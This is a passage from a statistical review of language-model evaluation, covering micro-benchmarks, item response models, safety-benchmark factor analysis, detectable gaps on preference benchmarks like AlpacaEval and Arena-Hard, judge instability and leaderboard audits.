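The test is equally precise in every row. A narrower range of scores lowers the rank correlation, an effect statisticians call range restriction. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured the smallest gap on a full benchmark at which a short version still puts two models in the right order at least 80% of the time. With ten well-chosen questions, that gap was 6 points on both BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and GPQA, a science exam. But the rank correlation was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard, where the models' scores ran from 25 to 75, and 0.43 on GPQA, where they ran only from 21 to 45.

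They also compared 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a comparison closer to an alignment experiment. With 25 questions, no selection method could reliably order models less than 5 points apart, and 51% of the pairs were that close. With 1,000 questions, the limit was 2 points for most methods. This standard is lenient, because getting the order right 80% of the time requires a gap of only 0.84 standard errors. A significant result with 80% power requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors, which would raise the 2-point limit to nearly 7 points.

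With about 250 questions or more, random sampling did about as well as the selection methods. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found much the same on 70 benchmarks. When a tenth of the questions in 44 text benchmarks were kept, scores on random subsets differed from the full-benchmark score by 3.2 points on average, and scores on ZipBench's subsets by 3.0. The paper's own method, BestRand, draws many random subsets and keeps the one on which a few trial models score closest to their average on a larger pool. Scores on its subsets differed by 2.7 points.

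BestRand is designed to reduce the error that arises when a subset of prompts happens to be easier or harder for all models than the full benchmark. This shared error cancels when two checkpoints answer the same prompts, so part of BestRand's improvement does not help compare training methods.

The main evidence that selected prompts can separate similar models is the experiment by Hofmann and colleagues, in which adaptive tests gave much smoother curves over pretraining. This result may not carry over to alignment methods, because neighboring checkpoints of one pretraining run differ mostly in how far training has progressed, while two alignment methods may improve different things. Hofmann and colleagues also cite a finding by Madaan and colleagues that efficient benchmarking methods can increase the variance between runs with different seeds.

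### The UK AI Security Institute's study

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, working with the UK AI Security Institute, published the largest item response study of safety benchmarks so far. They ran 192 chat models on 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks, collected one answer per prompt from each model, and graded each answer with that benchmark's own judge. They then removed prompts without usable variation, which left 5,067.

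They fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark, then looked for common factors in the resulting abilities of the 134 models with complete data. Three factors explained 77% of the variation, while one explained 47%. They called the first factor "refusal strictness". Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to the first. The third, contextual harm, had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

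Each factor had a fixed test of 25 prompts. The prompts were chosen using three quarters of the models and tested on the rest, and this was repeated for 20 random splits of the models.

| Factor | Error, selected prompts | Error, random prompts | Rank correlation, selected | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
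| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

In a blog post, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe these errors as about 5% of a standard deviation. If so, the rank correlations would be above 0.99, so the errors are more likely fractions of the full score, and 0.047 means 4.7 points. If two models' errors were independent, the refusal test could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more. Checkpoints from the same base model would share some of the error, but the test would still be far too imprecise to detect a two-point gap.

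Adaptive tests needed even fewer prompts. Ten adaptively chosen prompts estimated the scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, and reproduced the rankings with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. With 25 prompts, the error was 4% to 21% lower than with random sampling. By 50 prompts, random sampling did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

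That comparison favors random sampling, since a random subset's score approaches the full score as the subset grows. A selected test could do worse on it and still be better at telling two models apart, so the study's data on close pairs are more relevant.

A 40-prompt test could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. The remaining 41 pairs had nearly the same abilities, and in 24 of them the two models were versions or sizes of a model from the same developer. Yet the two models in each of the 41 pairs received different grades on a median of 1,052 prompts, or 21% of the total.

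Some of the 1,052 differences are noise. When the same model answered the prompts twice, the median share of grades that changed was 2.8% on one benchmark and 25% on TruthfulQA, where the judge is sensitive to small changes in wording. If the other six benchmarks resembled the first, a model's grades would change on about 320 prompts in total. If they all resembled TruthfulQA, noise could explain all 1,052 differences. But the pattern of answers to 500 prompts was stable enough to identify 13 of 14 models, so many of the differences are probably real.

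Longer tests can detect smaller gaps in pass rate. For two models that differ on 21% of prompts, a test of 40 prompts can reliably detect a gap of about 20 points, while a test of 5,067 can detect one of 1.8 points. But if the disagreements favor each model equally often, the average pass rates stay tied however many prompts there are, and only a breakdown by type of prompt can show how the models differ.

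### What the fitted models assume

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* that, under the two-parameter model, a language model with higher ability is more likely to pass every prompt. If that is true, a researcher can test two training methods on the prompts that separate them best, and the method that does better on those will do better on all prompts. If several abilities are involved, the choice of prompts can determine which method does better.

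The safety benchmarks clearly violate this assumption. A training method that makes a model refuse more raises its HarmBench score and lowers its OR-Bench-Hard score. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged the three refusal benchmarks as published, 25 adaptive prompts reproduced the ranking with a correlation of 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised the correlation to 0.96. For the average of all eight benchmarks, this reversal helped more than any method of selecting prompts.

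Hofmann and colleagues got worse results on capability benchmarks when they fitted several abilities instead of one. But *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a high average correlation between prompts can hide several abilities, so selecting prompts for high correlation may narrow what the test measures.

The fitted models also assume that once ability is known, passing one prompt gives no information about passing another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that this can fail even though a language model doesn't remember earlier questions, because two prompts may paraphrase each other, share a passage or reward the same narrow trick. Li and colleagues found that the leftover correlations averaged close to zero, and only about 1% of question pairs on HellaSwag exceeded 0.2. This supports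 the assumption for the whole benchmark, but less so for a selected test. Results on prompts that share a trick rise and fall together across models, which can inflate the prompts' estimated discrimination and make them more likely to be selected.

Open-ended answers are a harder case. If a judge grades one answer against ten criteria, the ten grades are not independent, because they all depend on the quality of the same answer. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) lists this among its limitations.

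Calibration also takes many models. Takayama and Shimizu found that the uncertainty of prompt parameters falls only with the square root of the number of models. Zimmer, Draxler and Debelak (2025), in *Power Analysis for the Wald, LR, Score, and Gradient Tests*, mention a rule of thumb of at least 250 respondents for one statistical model of graded answers, but warn that such rules are imprecise.

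Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested their calibration by splitting the set of models into two halves. They picked the 25 most discriminating prompts using one half and estimated those prompts' discrimination again using the other. With an ordinary fit, the prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Assuming in advance that extreme values are unlikely raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so a test whose prompts keep 68% of their discrimination provides a little under half the expected information and needs about twice as many prompts as planned.

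The estimates also become less accurate for later models. A new training method may be a bigger change than a new release, because it can alter which prompts are hard for a model.

### Differential item functioning

Psychologists worry that a test question may be harder for one group of people than for another group of equal ability. Zimmer and colleagues define this problem, differential item functioning, as items not measuring the same thing for all test takers. In the two-parameter model, it can mean that a prompt's difficulty depends on the group *g*:

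$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b_g)}}$$

For alignment research, the groups would be checkpoints trained with different methods. If one method makes every prompt easier by the same amount, it has only raised ability. Prompts show differential functioning if their difficulty still differs between methods after accounting for ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) makes the same distinction for translated benchmarks, separating shifts in prompt parameters across a whole language from shifts limited to particular questions.

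A training method could easily improve a model's responses to some prompts and worsen its responses to others. Preference data full of long, structured answers may help on requests for advice but hurt on requests for one sentence. Training on refusals may help with dangerous requests but hurt with innocent ones that mention weapons. A loss function that changes how confident a model is may also change which multiple-choice option it prefers when unsure.

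Luo and colleagues compare two versions of Mistral 7B, one trained with CPO and the other with R-DPO, a variant of DPO. On 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, the two models differ by 17 correct answers. On 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names, they differ by four. But on those where the correct option is A, the CPO model leads by about 30 points, and where it is C, the R-DPO model leads by about 35.

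A short test made mostly of questions whose answer is A would therefore show CPO far ahead. Luo and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, and with only one checkpoint per method, the difference could come from the training run rather than the method. Some of it may also come from the grading. In a separate experiment with 18 other models, which option was correct mattered more when the researchers scored the option's letter than its text.

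The pattern extends beyond option letters. Luo and colleagues also fitted a map of language models and questions, in which a model does better on questions closer to it. The map improved predictions of held-out answers, even after accounting for the task and the correct answer.

Checking a single prompt for differential functioning takes many answers. If two methods pass the prompt about half the time, detecting a 10-point difference in difficulty takes about 390 answers from each, and those answers should come from several training runs. It is more practical to divide the prompts into a few types in advance and check whether the gap between the methods varies across types.

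### When concentrating the judgments helps

Lee analyzed a related question mathematically. Suppose a researcher has a fixed budget of *B* judgments to divide among several types of prompt. Type *i* makes up a share $w_i$ of the prompts and has preference margin $\delta_i$. If it receives $N_i$ judgments, the total evidence of a difference is roughly proportional to

$$\sum_i N_i\,\delta_i^2$$

If the margin is the same for every type, this sum is $B\delta^2$ however the judgments are divided, so no allocation helps. Lee's first allocation theorem covers the worst case, in which the difference may lie anywhere among the types. The whole difference could then be in the type with the fewest judgments relative to its share. Giving each type judgments in proportion to its share protects best against this, because no type then has relatively fewer than another. Up to constant factors, no other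 allocation has a lower worst-case risk of error.

The second theorem covers differences that are concentrated in a few types. A two-stage procedure then does better:

1. Collect the same small number of judgments for every type.
2. Keep the types with the largest squared margins, perhaps the top 10% to 30%.
3. Spend the rest of the budget on those types, and base the test only on these new judgments.

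For example, suppose there are ten equally common types, and method B wins 60% of the verdicts on one of them and half on the others. B then wins 51% overall, and that one-point margin over an even split takes 19,600 verdicts to detect. With 100 verdicts per type in the first stage, the type on which B is better will be among the top three about four times in five. If it is, another 1,760 verdicts on those three types are enough for 80% power, for a total of 2,760.

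The example works because B has a ten-point margin on one type. With the minimum screening that Lee recommends, 20 types would get about 30 judgments each, and each estimated margin would have a standard error of 9 points. If two alignment methods differ by 3 points on the type that separates them most, the first stage would select types almost at random.

Lee suggests using the procedure when the top types hold at least 1.5 or 2 times their proportional share of the squared margins. That rule is too easy to satisfy when the margins are raw estimates. If there were many types and none had a true difference, the top fifth would still hold about 65% of the total by chance, more than three times its share.

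The two-stage test can establish that the methods differ somewhere, but not which is better overall. Squaring the score differences removes their sign, so a method that wins by ten points on code and loses by ten on advice still produces a strong signal.

The benefit was small on real votes. Lee replayed existing judgments as if a researcher had collected them in two stages. For Chatbot Arena, with prompts grouped into broad types such as language, power did not improve on average. For MT-Bench, it rose from 6.7% to 8.1% across 15 pairs of models. Both figures are barely above the 5% expected when the models do not differ.

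### Harder questions and small samples

Developers of benchmarks for AI agents often use fewer than 1,000 tasks, and sometimes fewer than 100, perhaps because success on a hard task seems so informative. Wang accepts even a single task in extreme cases, such as when a model solves an important open problem. But a task like that is informative only if success is very unlikely beforehand, so most attempts fail, as expected. Once models succeed fairly often, each success is less informative and the usual statistics apply. Two agents that disagree on 30% of 100 tasks must differ by about 15 percentage points for a reliable result.

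A long task usually ends in a single pass or fail, which gives at most one bit of information. Wang suggests that smaller and harder benchmarks will need to extract more information from each task. A job interviewer, by comparison, watches how a candidate solves a problem as well as whether they solve it.

Wang is skeptical of item response theory for a similar reason. When a model's answers to the same question vary a lot, a few questions can't give a reliable signal, and it is hard to tell a bad question from an unlucky answer. Averaging many answers or calibrating on hundreds of models weakens this argument, but it applies fully to a new alignment benchmark that has only one answer per question from each of a few dozen models.

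### What a score on selected prompts means

Selecting prompts that separate two models changes what the average win rate measures. In the earlier example, testing only the quarter of prompts on which method B wins 60% of the verdicts cut the test from 3,140 verdicts to 196. If B and DPO tie on the remaining prompts, the short test correctly identifies B as the better method. But if DPO wins 54% of the verdicts on those prompts, the short test would still favor B even though B's overall win rate is 49.5%.

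Researchers can correct for how the prompts were selected by reweighting the results. They give every prompt a known chance of selection and divide its result by that chance, so prompts from an undersampled type count for more. The estimate then describes the original mix of prompts, as long as every prompt had some chance of being selected.

For pairwise verdicts, however, reweighting cancels nearly all of the reduction in sample size. Each verdict has about the same variance whether or not the prompt separates the methods well, so the most efficient way to estimate the overall win rate is to sample each type of prompt in proportion to its share. That takes the original 3,140 verdicts, whereas dividing the verdicts equally between the revealing quarter of prompts and the rest would take about 3,900.

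Selecting prompts can still reduce the number of verdicts needed when many prompts produce ties. If a researcher knows that half the prompts always tie, skipping them halves the number of verdicts without changing the target. The same applies to pass-or-fail prompts that both checkpoints always pass or always fail. Reweighting preserves the benefit of removing these useless prompts, but not that of favoring the most revealing ones.

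Evaluators could also select the prompts on separate data, so that B's lucky wins in a pilot don't count in the final result. Yauney and colleagues checked how well short tests predicted results on questions not used in the selection, and found almost no loss in predictive accuracy when selecting from a whole benchmark and a modest loss when selecting within each subject. But using separate data doesn't restore the original mix of prompts, so if only coding prompts are selected, the test still measures only coding.

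The original mix of prompts isn't always the right one to test on, either. Arena-Hard deliberately uses difficult prompts, and a company that sells a coding assistant may care only about these. Testing on selected prompts is fine if the paper's claim is limited to prompts of that kind. Lee warns that margins measured on curated prompts may not carry over to open-ended use, and so recommends planning conservatively.

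### An experiment that would settle the dispute

None of these studies repeatedly trained several alignment methods from one base model and then compared short tests on the results. An experiment that did so could go like this:

1. Train four methods ten times each from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. Add some deliberately undertrained DPO runs, so that the set includes gaps of different sizes.
2. Use other models and the starting checkpoint to calibrate a large pool of prompts that a program can grade. Then fix a random test, a selected test and a reweighted test, each with versions of 250 and 1,000 prompts.
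3. Run every checkpoint on a separate reference set of 20,000 prompts, drawn from the uses that the paper wants to make claims about. For two checkpoints that disagree on 20% of prompts, this set can detect a gap of about 0.9 points.
4. For each size of gap on the reference set, count how often each short test finds a significant difference in the right direction, and how often in the wrong one.
5. Compare two batches of answers from the same checkpoint to measure false positives.

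Selection would be better than random sampling if tests with 250 selected prompts detected as many true differences as tests with 1,000 random ones, without ranking the wrong method higher more often. If they detected more differences but also produced more of these reversals, the selected prompts would be measuring something different from the reference set. The ten runs per method would help explain the reversals, which would point to differential item functioning if they appeared in every run of a method and to luck in training if they varied with the seed.

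## What current benchmarks and leaderboards can resolve

The benchmarks in alignment papers are much smaller than the 20,000-prompt reference set in that experiment. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, the original Arena-Hard has 500 and MT-Bench has 80, according to *SimPO* (2024). Tests of this size can detect large improvements, but many reported gains are near or below the smallest difference these tests can detect.

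### Prompt counts and detectable gaps

With one head-to-head verdict on each of *n* prompts, the minimum detectable effect near a 50% win rate is 2.8 × 50/√*n*, or 140/√*n* points. For AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, that is 4.9 points. IFEval has no verdicts, so its row in the table uses Wang's rule of thumb for paired differences, with both models passing about 80% of the prompts:

$$2.8\times\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{541}}=4.8\text{ points}$$

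These figures are for comparing two particular checkpoints. The next column is for comparing two training methods with one run each, assuming scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Usual scoring | Published uncertainty | Detectable gap, two checkpoints (points) | Detectable gap, two methods (points) | Leads that papers claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
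| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | Win rate against a fixed model | Standard error of about 1.4 points | 4.9 | 6.3 | 2.4 to 4.8 points |
| Arena-Hard, first version | 500 | Win rate against a fixed model | 95% interval of about ±2 points | 6.3 | 7.4 | −1.6 to 6.2 points |
| Arena-Hard, second version | 750 | Win rate against a fixed model | – | 5.1 | 6.5 | – |
| MT-Bench | 80, with two turns each | Rating out of 10 | None in *SimPO* | 15.7 | 16.1 | 0 to 0.1 on the rating scale |
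| IFEval | 541 | Checks by a program | Under 1 point between runs | 4.8 | 6.2 | – |
| Public Arena | 10,000 or more votes per model | Human votes | 95% intervals | 2.0 | 4.4 | – |

The claimed leads are Sun's 2.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO's margins over its best rival in each setting. The 15.7 points for MT-Bench is the smallest lead it could detect if a judge compared two models' answers directly. In the last row, each model has 10,000 votes against similar opponents, which is about as precise as 5,000 votes between the two. For other benchmarks, the smallest detectable lead in points is 140/√*n* for *n* head-to-head verdicts, and 280√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*) for code-scored tests such as IFBench, where *n* is the number of prompts and *p* is the models' accuracy.

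The claimed leads aren't quite comparable to the detectable gaps, because AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare each method with a baseline model instead of its rival. For two scores near 25%, Wang's rule gives a detectable difference of about 4.3 points on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and 5.4 on Arena-Hard's 500, so neither benchmark can reliably detect a two-point lead.

SimPO's results are stronger than that. In four settings, it led the best rival on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate by 3.6 to 4.8 points. By Wang's rule, each lead is two to three standard errors from zero, and the four combined are about five standard errors from zero, so chance in the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain them. Chance variation between training runs is harder to rule out. The leads average 4.1 points, and each compares single runs. If scores varied between runs as much as in *ActiveUltraFeedback*,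 that average would be only about two standard errors from zero.

*SimPO* also found that the methods' scores were closer when a better reward model chose the training pairs. DPO and SimPO then both had a raw win rate of 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2, and on Arena-Hard IPO scored 36.6% and SimPO 36.5%. SimPO still led by 5.5 points on the length-controlled win rate.

Some papers report relative gains, which look larger than the same gains in points. *SGDPO* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its variant scores up to 9.19% higher than DPO. If DPO scores 30% on a benchmark, a relative gain of 9.19% is 2.8 points.

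### Published intervals that are too narrow

Arena-Hard's published confidence intervals probably understate its uncertainty. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) calculates them by resampling 1,000 judgments. These cover only 500 prompts, because the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders. The two judgments of a pair usually agree, so the second adds little information.

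SimPO's checkpoint based on the instruction-tuned Llama 3, for example, scored 33.8% with an interval from 32.0 to 35.9, which implies a standard error of 1.0 points. Plain wins and losses on 500 prompts would give a standard error of 2.1 points. Ties and split verdicts lower the standard error, but it would fall to 1.0 only if nearly every prompt the checkpoint didn't lose were a tie or a split.

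The earlier estimate that a paired analysis of ORPO and DPO could detect a 2.7-point difference on Arena-Hard relied on intervals of this kind. A more realistic detectable difference is about five points.

AlpacaEval's length-controlled scores raise a similar doubt. For Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter checkpoints, the standard errors are 0.7 to 0.8 points with length control and about 1.3 without. Correcting for length shouldn't make the estimate more precise than the verdicts it is based on, so the smaller standard errors probably leave out some of the noise.

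Confidence intervals do not account for clerical errors. *SimPO* reports results for the pretrained Llama 3 model in two tables, but the AlpacaEval scores of three rival methods are switched around between them. CPO's Arena-Hard score is also 5.8% in one table and 11.6% in the other.

Results also change when another group repeats the work. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) reports a length-controlled win rate of 29.0% for SimPO on an instruction-tuned Mistral model. The original SimPO paper reports 32.1% for what appears to be the same setup, a difference about as large as many claimed improvements.

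### Why MT-Bench rarely separates methods

*SimPO* reports that MT-Bench shows "poor separability across different methods". The paper suggests that small differences in MT-Bench scores may be random, because the benchmark has few questions and the judge scores each answer separately.

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the nine preference-trained versions of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 scored between 6.7 and 7.0 on MT-Bench, while their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 26.9% to 44.7%. SimPO's standing on MT-Bench also depended on the judge. It tied or narrowly led the best rival in all four settings with GPT-4 Turbo, but trailed in all four by 0.1 to 0.3 with the older GPT-4.

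*Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* notes that a model often got different scores on the same MT-Bench question. The paper describes AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard as more trustworthy, and includes MT-Bench only so that readers can compare its results with earlier papers.

MT-Bench can still detect a drastic change. When the same researchers trained SimPO on several datasets, its score fell from 29.0% to 14.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 7.2 to 6.3 on MT-Bench.

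### What the separability statistic measures

Li, Chiang and colleagues define separability as the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. They calculated it for 20 models, or 190 pairs, from April 2024:

| Benchmark | Separability | Pairs with separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 87.4% | 166 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 83.2% | 158 |
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 43 |

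If two scores have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart. For independent scores, that gap is 2.77 standard errors of the difference, close to the 2.8 used in the minimum detectable effect. Separability is therefore roughly the share of pairs whose measured gap is at least the minimum detectable effect for an unpaired comparison.

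The share of pairs a benchmark can separate depends on the models as much as on the benchmark. The 20 models ranged from Vicuna 33B to GPT-4 Turbo, so most of the gaps were large. The same rule separates a much smaller share of pairs when the models differ only in alignment method. Among the SimPO paper's nine preference-trained versions of the instruction-tuned Llama 3, 15 of 36 pairs (42%) have separate Arena-Hard intervals, but none of the six pairs among DPO, IPO, R-DPO and SimPO do. Among the eight methods that Gorbatovski and colleagues trained at 8 billion parameters, 14 of 28 pairs have separate intervals, but again none of the pairs among the four methods with pairwise losses do. Even these shares are probably too high, because the intervals are too narrow.

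Li, Chiang and colleagues also measure agreement with human votes, because a benchmark can separate models but rank them wrongly. A pair of models scores 1 if the benchmark and the public Arena both separate them and agree on the order, −1 if both separate them but disagree, and 0 if either can't separate them. The average was 0.91 for Arena-Hard and 0.27 for MT-Bench. MT-Bench's rank correlation with the Arena was still 0.90, which again shows that a benchmark can have a high correlation and leave pairs unresolved.

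The same caution applies to *WildBench* (2024), which reports a strong correlation with human judgments. It tests 40 proprietary and public models on difficult requests from real users.

### Difficulty, floors and ceilings

Arena-Hard separates models well partly because it includes only prompts that met at least six of seven quality criteria, such as specificity and complexity. In a check on three pairs of models, the stronger model's win rate generally rose with the number of criteria a prompt met.

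Li, Chiang and colleagues also tested the method on another collection of user conversations, where 250 selected prompts had a separability of 86.7%, compared with 75.6% for 250 random ones. This is a fair test of selection because the sets were the same size, but it again used models of very different ability.

Hard prompts can produce a floor effect when checkpoints are weak. In *SimPO*, the pretrained Llama 3 model scored 3.3% on Arena-Hard after fine-tuning, and preference training raised that score to at most 23.4%.

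IFEval has the opposite problem once models pass most of its prompts. The detectable gap shrinks as accuracy rises, but the room for improvement shrinks faster:

| Accuracy on IFEval | Detectable gap (points) | Share of remaining failures a better method must fix |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0 | 12% |
| 80% | 4.8 | 24% |
| 90% | 3.6 | 36% |
| 95% | 2.6 | 52% |

At 95% accuracy, a model fails about 27 of the 541 prompts, and a new method would have to fix about 14 of those failures without causing any new ones. A small change to the loss function is unlikely to produce a gain that large.

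### A fixed judge can still change its verdicts

Researchers often fix the judge's version and set its temperature to zero, which makes it choose its most probable output at every step. They expect the same input to then produce the same verdict. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested this by having four judges each score the same stored answers from ten models ten times. The answers came from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and the first version of Arena-Hard, though one judge didn't finish AlpacaEval.

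The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, disagreed with itself on 4.9% of Arena-Hard verdicts and 5.3% of AlpacaEval verdicts when Ayyagari compared two runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on only 0.13% of Arena-Hard verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 9.7% on AlpacaEval. (The cloud provider may have returned some stored verdicts, so the true rates could be higher, and the judges may differ less than they seem to.)

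Most of this noise averaged out over a whole benchmark. No model switched between beating the baseline and losing to it, and Gemini's top three stayed the same in every run. The less stable judges changed the order of models with close scores. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least 51% of comparisons between runs.

The choice of prompts had a larger effect. Ayyagari repeatedly resampled the prompts along with the judge's runs, and called two neighboring models indistinguishable if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the resamples. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine neighboring pairs on Arena-Hard and four of the nine on AlpacaEval were indistinguishable. Averaging all ten of the judge's runs changed neither count.

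If two runs disagree on 4.9% of verdicts, the judge's inconsistency contributes about 0.025, half the disagreement rate, to the variance of each verdict, which totals 0.25 near a 50% win rate. Removing the inconsistency entirely would help about as much as adding 11% more prompts. The benefit would be larger for near-identical checkpoints, which produce more close calls.

Ayyagari concludes that gaps under 3 points on Arena-Hard, or under 0.2 points on MT-Bench, are within the noise. These thresholds depend on the number of prompts and on the ten models in the study. They also come from a lenient test, which counts a lead of 1.645 standard errors as a difference. If a 3-point gap just passes that test, reliable detection takes a gap of about 5 points, in line with the estimate from Wang's rule. The same conversion gives about 0.34 points for MT-Bench. The MT-Bench threshold has less support,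 because the resampling of neighboring pairs covered only the other two benchmarks.

MT-Bench scores also depend heavily on which model judges the answers. The same answers averaged 9.6 with Gemini as the judge and 7.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a reader can't compare MT-Bench scores from two papers that used different judges. Gemini's scores also left little room at the top of the scale for better answers to score higher.

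Ayyagari also checked 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. With Gemini as the judge, 12 of them held in all ten runs, but only eight held in every run with every judge. In one case, Gemini was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above a Qwen model. That may be self-preference, but it could also come from differences in how judges score unfinished answers, since about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers hit a length limit.

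### Two audits of accuracy leaderboards

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* applies a stricter test to benchmarks with right and wrong answers. A gap counts as resolved only if it is at least 2.8 standard errors, the size that a benchmark can detect with 80% power.

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, 11 of 40 comparisons were unresolved. The 40 comparisons covered every pairing of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks. The unresolved ones were all seven with score gaps of up to 2 points and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 comparisons with larger gaps were resolved.

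A statistically significant gap can still be too small for a benchmark to detect reliably. On HellaSwag, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B were 0.46 points apart over 10,042 questions. Two standard tests gave *p* = 0.049 and *p* = 0.054. Even if the true gap is 0.46 points, a new set of questions of the same size would show a significant difference only about half the time.

Even with 12,032 questions, MMLU-Pro left four of the nine pairs of neighboring models in the top ten unresolved. Grouping the questions by subject raised the number of unresolved pairs to six, and using four groups based on difficulty raised it to all nine, so the result depends heavily on how the questions are grouped.

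A third audit found far less support for leaderboard rankings. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined 394 claims that one model beats the next-ranked model from a different provider, based on average scores across the six benchmarks in the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 cases, the lead was not statistically significant at the 5% level, even in an ordinary one-sided test.

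The audits differ in their models, their tests and the number of questions:

| Audit | Comparisons | Questions or prompts | Lead needed (standard errors) | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayyagari, Arena-Hard | Neighbors among 10 varied models | 500 | 1.645 | 6 of 9 |
| Ayyagari, AlpacaEval 2 | Neighbors among 10 varied models | 805 | 1.645 | 4 of 9 |
| *Resolution Diagnostics*, Open LLM Leaderboard | All pairs of 5 models on 4 tasks | Up to 10,042 per task | 2.8 | 11 of 40 |
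| *Resolution Diagnostics*, MMLU-Pro | Neighbors among the top 10 models | 12,032 | 2.8 | 4 of 9 |
| Yang and Chen, Open LLM Leaderboard | Neighbors among 395 models | 28,659 in total | 1.645 | 391 of 394 |

(The counts for Ayyagari use Gemini as the judge.)

Yang and Chen's much higher rate probably comes from ranking 395 models together, which leaves neighboring models with nearly the same score. Their standard and number of questions don't explain it, because they used the more lenient standard and the most questions. The median lead between neighbors was only 0.17 standard errors. Raising it to 1.645 standard errors would take about 94 times as many questions, or 2.7 million.

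The choice of standard matters more for MMLU-Pro, where the lenient standard would leave two of the nine pairs unsupported instead of four. The third-ranked model's lead over the fourth is about 1.66 standard errors, just enough to pass, and the eighth's lead over the ninth is about 2.7.

For alignment papers, the results broken down by gap size are more useful than these overall rates. Even accuracy benchmarks with over a thousand questions did not resolve gaps of up to 2 points, and the usual preference benchmarks are smaller.

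An average over several benchmarks can be less precise than you would expect from its total number of questions. Yang and Chen studied an average of GSM8K, which had 1,319 questions, and MMLU, which had 14,042. Because both benchmarks had equal weight, GSM8K, the smaller benchmark, contributed 91% of the variance. Adding more MMLU questions would hardly have made the average more precise.

### Private variants and the public Arena

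A developer may privately test many versions of a model and submit only the best, so its score is partly luck. In their audit, Yang and Chen mainly calculate how many versions the developer could have tested before its published lead would stop being significant.

The top model's lead on the Open LLM Leaderboard was 2.61 standard errors, which remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to 11 private versions. The third-ranked model's lead was 1.81 standard errors, which is no longer significant after a correction for three.

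The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the versions make similar mistakes, because similar versions provide fewer independent chances for a lucky score. For ten DPO models trained from the same base with different settings, Yang and Chen found a median correlation of 0.81 between the models' score errors. With that correlation, the inflation from choosing among five settings in the earlier example falls from nearly 1.2 standard errors to about 0.5. The true figure for AlpacaEval is probably between these two, because fresh answers and the judge's verdicts add noise that different checkpoints don't share.

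The public Arena has also drawn major criticism for allowing private testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documented that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 there before one release and published the best. If 27 equally good variants each collected their own votes, the best would score about two standard errors above its true level. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang et al., 2025) raised another problem, which is that anyone who can identify a model's answers can vote for that model.

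The Arena's large number of votes makes it more precise than the preference benchmarks, but comparing training methods with it would require votes on several checkpoints per method.

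## Dividing a fixed budget among prompts, judges and training runs

Researchers who want to detect smaller differences can pay for more prompts, answers, verdicts, judges or training runs. Which helps most depends on how large each source of error is and how much it costs to reduce.

### Which source of error is largest

Messing split the variance of two benchmarks' average scores into components and found that the largest source of variance differed between them. On AILuminate, the safety benchmark with three judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, differences between prompts for 20.8%, and judges' disagreements over particular answers for another 16.7%. On MMLU, which is scored with an answer key instead of judges, the questions accounted for about 80% and the wording of the instructions for under 3%.

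Messing also projected that, on AILuminate, going from one judge and one wording to three of each would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Adding more wordings and eight repeats of everything would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%.

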